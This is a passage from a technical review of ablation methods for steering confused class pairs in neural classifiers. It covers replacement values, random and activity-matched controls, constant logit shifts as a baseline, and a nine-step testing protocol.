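In another experiment, a "tower" feature responded both to churches and to petrol pumps with tower-like shapes. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, and strengthening it raised accuracy on petrol pumps. According to Flovik, this is because the network can also recognise churches by other features, such as stained glass, but relies heavily on the tower shape for older, column-shaped pumps.

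The tower feature shows that removing evidence shared by two classes can hurt accuracy on one much more than on the other. This could change the direction of a confusion, but only if the misclassified pumps were labeled as churches, which can't be determined from the accuracies. The edit also affected chain saws, an unrelated class, whose accuracy rose slightly when Flovik suppressed the feature and fell when Flovik strengthened it.

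Ten autoencoders trained from different starting points learned different features but gave nearly identical suppression curves. The classifier's training mattered more. Flovik could suppress every class almost completely in networks trained with batches of 8 to 16 images, but only some classes in networks trained with batches of 64 to 128.

Side effects were also larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. One feature there responded to babies, boys and girls. Similar classes are the most likely to share features, so the method may be least precise for confused pairs.

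### Suppressing single features in an aircraft classifier

Aircraft are a harder test than churches and golf balls because some types differ only in small details. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, to recognise 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma then trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the network's last feature layer, which has 768 channels and 7 × 7 positions.

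Sharma picked eight features that responded to recognisable parts, such as landing gear or cockpits, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most. To suppress a feature, Sharma set it to zero, converted the autoencoder's output back into channel activations and ran the rest of the network. For comparison, Sharma also blurred the same part of the photograph. The margin here is the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class.

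| Intervention | Average fall in margin | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Feature suppressed at one position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature suppressed at all 49 positions | 0.113 | 0% |
| Random feature suppressed at all 49 positions | 0.001 | 0% |
| Patch blurred | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Patch and its surroundings blurred | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Random region of the same kind blurred | 1.106 | 4.5% |

Suppressing a chosen feature everywhere had a much larger effect than suppressing a random one, but never changed a prediction. Blurring the patch and its surroundings lowered the margin by almost 5 on average and changed only 22% of predictions, so most of these images were probably far from the border between two classes. If the effects of features added up, it would take more than 40 features of average strength to match that blur. Sharma leaves suppressing groups of features to future work. On aircraft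 that the network nearly confuses, a much smaller group might be enough to change the prediction.

The results for individual features are more useful for steering than the average. Subtracting the fall in the margin from the fall in the true class's logit shows how far the strongest rival's logit moved:

| What the feature mainly responds to | Fall in true-class logit | Fall in margin | Change in strongest rival's logit |
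|---|---|---|---|
| Wings and engines of the Boeing 747 | 0.237 | 0.352 | +0.115 |
| Struts between the wings of biplanes | 0.121 | 0.186 | +0.065 |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | 0.081 | 0.033 | −0.048 |
| Passenger windows of airliners | 0.074 | 0.016 | −0.058 |

The window feature acts like the fur channel in the invented cat example. It supports the true aircraft and its strongest rival almost equally, so removing it barely changes the margin. The Boeing 747 feature supports the true class and also counts against the rival, so it separates the two better. Ranking features by their effect on the true class's logit would put the cockpit feature slightly above the window feature, but it wouldn't show that neither does much to separate the classes. Because the strongest rival can change from image to image, these averages don't show whether a feature separates any two particular aircraft.

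Removing evidence may also fail to change a prediction that replacing it would change. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), a ResNet-18 labelled a photograph "driveway" with a probability of 69%. The prediction stayed the same when the researchers removed the internal representation of the road. When they replaced it with that of a building, the prediction changed to an outdoor apartment building, with a probability of only 22%. This result comes from a single image, and the replacement would not count as steering by ablation because it added evidence for the new class.

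One could search for the smallest set of concepts whose removal changes the prediction. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) formally defines such sets, but its definition allows any new prediction. For a confused pair, the search would also have to require the new prediction to be the other class in the pair.

### Differences between the interventions

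The four main studies differ in what they change and in how much they reveal about errors in each direction:

| Study | What changes | Further training of the classifier | Errors in each direction | Effect on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | The network's weights, to imitate a corrected concept model | Ten epochs | Not reported; counts of corrected images only | Stable, slightly higher accuracy |
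| Li and colleagues | The training images, and through them the weights | Two epochs | Reported for the digits 2 and 7 only | Other errors fell by about 15% on CIFAR-10 |
| Flovik | The final weights, through a sparse feature | None | Shown in confusion matrices, but with no confused pair as the target | Small on Imagenette, larger on CIFAR-100 |
| *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* | The activations, through a sparse feature | None | Not reported | Not measured beyond each feature's top 50 patches |

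Further training can also correct errors that come from the last layer's biases, but it makes the result harder to interpret because the network can improve for reasons unrelated to the removed concept or pattern. Flovik's edit avoids this problem and is close to a group ablation. Applying it to cats and dogs would mainly require choosing channels by their effect on the margin and counting both cats labeled as dogs and dogs labeled as cats.

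## Controls that separate steering from general damage

Suppose a classifier mislabels 120 of 1,000 cats as dogs and 70 of 1,000 dogs as cats. After a researcher ablates a group of channels, it mislabels only 40 of the cats but 190 of the dogs. The ablation would look like a success if the researcher counted only the mislabeled cats, but total errors rose from 190 to 230.

The counts also don't show why the classifier's decisions changed. The removed channels may have carried misleading evidence for "dog". But the replacement values may have pushed images towards "cat", removing any other group of the same size might have had the same effect, or the ablation may have lowered every "dog" score by about the same amount.

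### Replacement values that never occur

Suppose one channel responds to pointed ears and another to floppy ears, and every cat or dog photograph activates exactly one of them, at a strength of 1. The two activations are then always (1, 0) or (0, 1). Zeroing both channels gives (0, 0), and replacing both with their means gives something like (0.5, 0.5). Neither combination occurred in training, so the later layers were not trained to respond sensibly to either.

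Mean ablation could favour either class by accident. If setting the ear channels to their mean values, (0.5, 0.5), happens to raise the "cat" logit, it will correct misclassified cats and create new errors on dogs, even if ears have nothing to do with the confusion. The ablation would then appear helpful when tested only on misclassified cats and harmful when tested only on dogs.

Replacing a channel's activations with a constant can also hide the channel's role. A network trained with dropout may learn to use a backup channel whenever the main one is inactive. Zeroing the main channel then activates the backup, so accuracy holds up and the main channel looks unimportant. Substituting activations from another photograph would not activate the backup, because the main channel is still active. Accuracy would instead fall, revealing the main channel's role, because the substituted activations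 carry the wrong information for the photograph being classified.

These are the main arguments for resample ablation, which uses only values that the channels produce. When a group of channels is ablated, all the values should come from the same source photograph. If the two ear channels get theirs from different photographs, the pair can be (0, 0) or (1, 1), which again never occurs in a single photograph.

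Values from a dog photograph can still add evidence for "dog". Taking them from photographs of a third class, such as trucks, would mostly avoid this. However, truck photographs probably leave many of the relevant channels near zero, which would make the test almost the same as zero ablation.

### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson propose a different solution, which is to search for the constant that changes the model's output least. In the notation introduced earlier, optimal ablation replaces a component's value with

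$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\; L\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X,a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big) ,$$

where $D$ is the chosen set of inputs and the loss $L$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's. They start at the component's mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average over the losses of fixed constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Like zero, mean and resample ablation, the optimal constant carries no information about the individual input, so any extra loss under those three methods must come from spoofing, the effect of the inserted value.

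The extra loss can be large. They ablated attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on the two-name completion task described earlier. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, almost 90% of the loss from zero ablation came from inserting the zero rather than from removing information. These components are much larger than a channel, so the figures may not carry over to image classifiers.

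Optimal ablation would make a steering test stricter. The constant is chosen to best preserve the intact model's predictions, including "dog" on the misclassified cats, rather than to match the true labels. If those cats still flip to "cat", the inserted constant is less likely to be the cause. The set $D$ used to fit the constant should contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, because a constant fitted to dogs alone could itself act as evidence for "dog".

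In the last layer, the choice of constant has a simple effect. If a researcher replaces each channel $c$ in a group $S$ with a constant $v_c$, the logit of class $k$ becomes

$$z_k - \sum_{c \in S} w_{k,c}\,a_c + \sum_{c \in S} w_{k,c}\,v_c .$$

The last sum is the same for every image, so zero, mean and optimal ablation differ only by a constant added to each logit. If the group adds 0.5 to the dog-minus-cat margin on average, switching from zero to mean ablation raises every image's margin by 0.5. This could reverse the direction of the confusion, although the network would separate cats from dogs exactly as well as before.

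### How much the form of ablation changes the result

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared three forms of ablation on the same neurons. For each of 46 tasks in four domains, such as grammar and arithmetic, they estimated which 0.1% of a language model's neurons mattered most, ablated those neurons and measured accuracy on the other tasks. Their main method, counterfactual ablation, replaces a neuron's activation with its value on a slightly altered question that has a different answer.

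They repeated the test with mean and zero ablation in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on tasks from the same domain and then on tasks from other domains:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
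| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three forms of ablation did more damage within the domain than outside it, so this result doesn't depend on the replacement value. Within a domain, counterfactual ablation did two to eight times as much damage as mean or zero ablation. Han and colleagues expected this, because the inserted values push the model toward a wrong answer. The neurons were also selected using an estimate of the counterfactual effect, which probably contributed. Neither mean nor zero ablation was consistently more damaging than the other.

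The same caution applies to a claim that an ablation corrected the classification of 80 cat photographs. The number could be several times higher if the researcher replaced the ablated activations with ones copied from other cat photographs than if the replacement was neutral.

Image models provide less evidence. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, a vision transformer's accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs fell from 80.3% to 48.7% when the researchers zeroed a random half of its attention neurons. Mean ablation also gave 48.7%, and replacing each neuron with its most common value gave 47.7%. The choice of neurons mattered more than the choice among these three constants. But most attention neurons have values centred on zero, so the three constants are often nearly the same. The choice of constant should matter more for a channel after a ReLU, because its mean is above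 zero. Resampling lowered accuracy further, to 39.3%, but the source images were random pixels, which are a poor substitute for other photographs.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that mean ablation gave more variable results than zero ablation in reward models, which score the answers of language models, so mean ablation is not always the gentler choice. It seems safest to use at least two forms of ablation and trust only the effects that appear with all of them.

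### Random groups of the same size

Even with a good replacement value, ablating a different group of channels might have changed the classification of just as many cat images. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more careful tests of this, in language models that accept audio. The models received a recording of a person describing a picture of a kitchen, a transcript, or both, and had to classify the speaker as cognitively healthy or impaired, a two-class decision much like cat versus dog.

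The researchers selected neurons using 15 recordings per class, all of which the model had classified correctly and with some confidence. They computed how often each neuron was active on healthy and on impaired speakers, and kept the 0.5% of neurons with the largest differences. They assigned each of these to the group, or "mask", of the class that activated it more often. Five models were reliable enough to test, and with different forms of input they produced 24 masks of about 2,200 to 23,600 neurons each.

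Zhao and colleagues zeroed each mask on 107 recordings of other people. They mainly measured the average probability of "impaired" and the average log-odds (the "impaired" logit minus the "healthy" logit). The log-odds can still show a change when the model is so confident that the probability hardly moves.

For comparison, they zeroed 20 random masks with the same number of neurons in every layer. Matching the total alone would not be enough, because neurons at different depths can have very different effects. If $x$ is the effect of the real mask, and $\bar y$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $K = 20$ random effects, the test statistic is

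$$t = \frac{x - \bar y}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/K}} .$$

This measures how unusual the real mask would be if it were another random mask. A mask passed only if it was unusual on both measures, in the predicted direction, after a correction for the number of masks.

Seven of the 24 masks passed. The four strongest changed the log-odds by 1.6 to 2.6, compared with an average of at most 0.17 for their random masks. In the model Kimi-Audio, one mask flipped 88% of the correctly classified healthy speakers to "impaired", while its random masks flipped an average of 16%.

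The effect of ablating the chosen channels should be compared with the effects of ablating random groups of channels, with each group, rather than each photograph, treated as a data point. When Zhao and colleagues treated each recording as a data point and compared each random mask with the other random masks, 75–95% of them had significant effects. Almost any two sets of neurons differ slightly in their effects, and a test with enough recordings will detect the difference. The same would happen with photographs.

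### Groups that are equally active

A random mask can still be too weak a control, because the selection favours neurons with particular levels of activity, and zeroing a very active neuron changes more than zeroing a less active one. Zhao and colleagues therefore drew another 20 control sets for each of the eight masks with the largest effects. In every layer, these sets matched the real mask on the number of neurons, how often they were active and their average activation.

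Six of the eight masks passed this test, including the four strongest. These are the results for three that passed and one that failed, with positive values meaning a shift towards "impaired":

| Model and class of the mask | Change in log-odds | Equally active sets (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio, healthy | +1.60 | +0.05 ± 0.60 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, impaired | −2.63 | −0.64 ± 0.86 |
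| Qwen3-Omni-30B, healthy | +1.77 | −0.16 ± 0.76 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, impaired | −0.83 | +1.60 ± 0.83 |

The last mask had passed the comparison with ordinary random masks. But most sets of equally active neurons moved the decisions further than it did, and in the opposite direction. The ordinary random masks did not reveal that active neurons in this model could have such large effects.

The effects also differed between the classes. In Kimi-Audio, the masks for "healthy" had the strongest effects, while in MiniCPM-o-4.5 the masks for "impaired" did. Finding a group of channels that moves decisions from dog to cat is therefore no evidence that another group could move them from cat to dog, so a researcher who wants to steer in both directions has to test each one.

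A larger mask did not always have a larger effect. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the size of the Kimi-Audio mask in the table, keeping all the original neurons, its effect on the probability of "impaired" fell from 0.267 to 0.064, because the added neurons cancelled most of the original effect. A researcher who tries several sizes and reports the best one will therefore tend to overstate the effect.

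To check for general damage, the researchers also had the models classify the speaker's gender. Six of the seven masks tested left these decisions unchanged. This is some evidence against general damage, but the models were nearly certain about gender, so these decisions were hard to change.

### Subtracting a constant from one logit

Beating random groups doesn't show that the removed neurons carried evidence about individual recordings. They could instead have raised one answer by a similar amount every time. To test this, Zhao and colleagues took the change in log-odds $d$ on each recording and computed

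$$\text{offset share} = \frac{\bar d^{\,2}}{\overline{d^2}} ,$$

the squared average change divided by the average squared change. It is 1 if every recording moves by the same amount and 0 if the changes cancel out. If four images move by 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the share is 0.98. If two move by 1 and two don't move at all, the average change is again 0.5, but the share is only 0.5.

For the four strongest masks, the share was between 0.61 and 0.91. When the researchers subtracted the average change from the ablated model's log-odds, 90–97% of its decisions matched those of the intact model. Removing thousands of carefully chosen neurons had therefore changed the decisions little more than adding a constant to the log-odds would have.

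The masks changed the order of the recordings, from most to least likely impaired, more than any of the random masks did, so the effect wasn't a pure shift. Two of the four masks also made the model slightly worse at telling the groups apart. None clearly made it better, which would be necessary to correct confused classes.

An image classifier needs the same comparison. Network A from the earlier example makes about 120 errors on cats and 70 on dogs because it scores images slightly too high for "dog". Subtracting a constant from every "dog" logit trades one kind of error for the other, as the table shows (ignoring third classes):

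| Intervention | Cats called dogs | Dogs called cats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 70 | 190 |
| Subtract 0.15 | 92 | 92 | 184 |
| Subtract 0.30 | 70 | 120 | 190 |
| Subtract 0.57 | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Ablate the group | 40 | 190 | 230 |

Subtracting 0.57 corrects as many cats as the ablation and misclassifies ten fewer dogs. The difference of ten dogs could be chance, but the ablation did no better than a constant shift, which uses no knowledge of the network's channels. If the ablation had given 40 and 120 instead, it would have been an improvement, because no constant shift produces both numbers in this network.

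The constant has long been used as a correction on its own, called "logit adjustment". *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) describes a version that Menon and colleagues proposed in 2021 for classifiers trained on unequal numbers of images per class. This version subtracts $\tau \log \pi_k$ from the logit of class $k$, where $\pi_k$ is the class's share of the training images and $\tau$ sets the strength. With twice as many dogs as cats and $\tau = 1$, the logit for "dog" falls by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ relative to the logit for "cat". This moves only the border between the classes and leaves the network's internal features unchanged. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that with two classes, this is equivalent to moving the decision threshold.

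The formula gives no correction if the training classes are equally large, as they are in CIFAR-10, so a researcher would have to fit the constant to the errors instead. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) does something similar for a classifier that separates real photographs from generated ones. It adds one constant to the classifier's logit, and a handful of labelled images is enough to choose that constant.

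A shift can also affect other classes. If $q_k$ is the probability of class $k$ before the correction, $\tilde q_k$ the probability after it and $b_k$ the constant added to its logit, *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that

$$\frac{\tilde q_{\text{dog}}}{\tilde q_{\text{cat}}} = e^{\,b_{\text{dog}} - b_{\text{cat}}}\;\frac{q_{\text{dog}}}{q_{\text{cat}}} .$$

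Subtracting 0.57 from the "dog" logit multiplies the odds of dog against cat by $e^{-0.57} \approx 0.57$ on every image. It does the same to the odds of dog against deer, so some predictions may change from dog to deer. The comparison is fair only if the researcher counts these changes for both the shift and the ablation.

### A protocol for one confused pair

1. Divide the images into three sets with no photographs in common. Use one to find the confused pair and choose the channels, another to set the replacement values and the constant shift, and the last only for the final test. Yavuz, in the study of 12-neuron groups, at first computed the replacement means from the same questions used in the test, and later switched to an independent set.

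2. Before the first test run, write down the layer, the size of the group, the replacement value, the expected direction and what would count as success. If the plan has to change, report the original result too. Yavuz first required a subset to remove half of the intact margin, and none of the 4,096 subsets did. The study then adopted a threshold relative to the full group's effect, before collecting more data, and still reported the failure.

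3. Run the intact and the ablated network on every test image and save all the logits, not only the predicted class. The numbers need enough precision to show small effects. Yavuz had to repeat one experiment because a 16-bit format was too coarse for the effects of single neurons.

4. Count how many cats and dogs move between "cat", "dog" and any third class, since the totals can hide a lot. In the invented example, the fall from 120 to 40 could mean that 60 misclassified cats became "cat" and 35 became "deer", while 15 cats that the network had right became "dog". The ablation would then have corrected only 60 cats, not 80.

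5. Report the accuracy of every other class separately, above all the classes that resemble the pair, such as foxes and wolves. *Error correction in multiclass image classification of facial emotion on unbalanced samples* (2025) found that a correction mostly preserved a classifier's other predictions, but could distort them for emotions similar to each other.

6. Ablate random groups with the same number of channels in the same layer, and a second set of groups that are also equally active. Compare both error rates, because a random group may correct many cats simply by damaging "dog". With $K$ random groups, a ranking can't give a p-value below $1/(K+1)$, so 20 groups allow 0.048 at best. In the last layer, where the effects are simple sums, a researcher can easily test thousands.

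7. Choose a constant that lowers the rate of cats called dogs as much as the ablation does, using the second set of images. Apply it to the test images and compare the two interventions on the dogs. Only the dogs on which they disagree matter. If the ablation alone misclassifies 30 and the shift alone misclassifies 20, then $z = (30-20)/\sqrt{30+20} \approx 1.4$, which is not a reliable difference.

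8. Repeat the test with another form of replacement, such as activations from other photographs. In the last layer, switching from one constant to another would only add a further shift, so it is not an independent check.

9. Train several networks from different random starting weights and repeat the whole procedure in each, including the choice of channels, since a channel may have no counterpart in another network. Zhao and colleagues found that three of their four strongest masks also worked on a second collection of recordings, but they used released models and did not retrain any. If the ablation does better than the constant shift in all five of five networks, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 32, assuming that either intervention is equally likely to win in each network.
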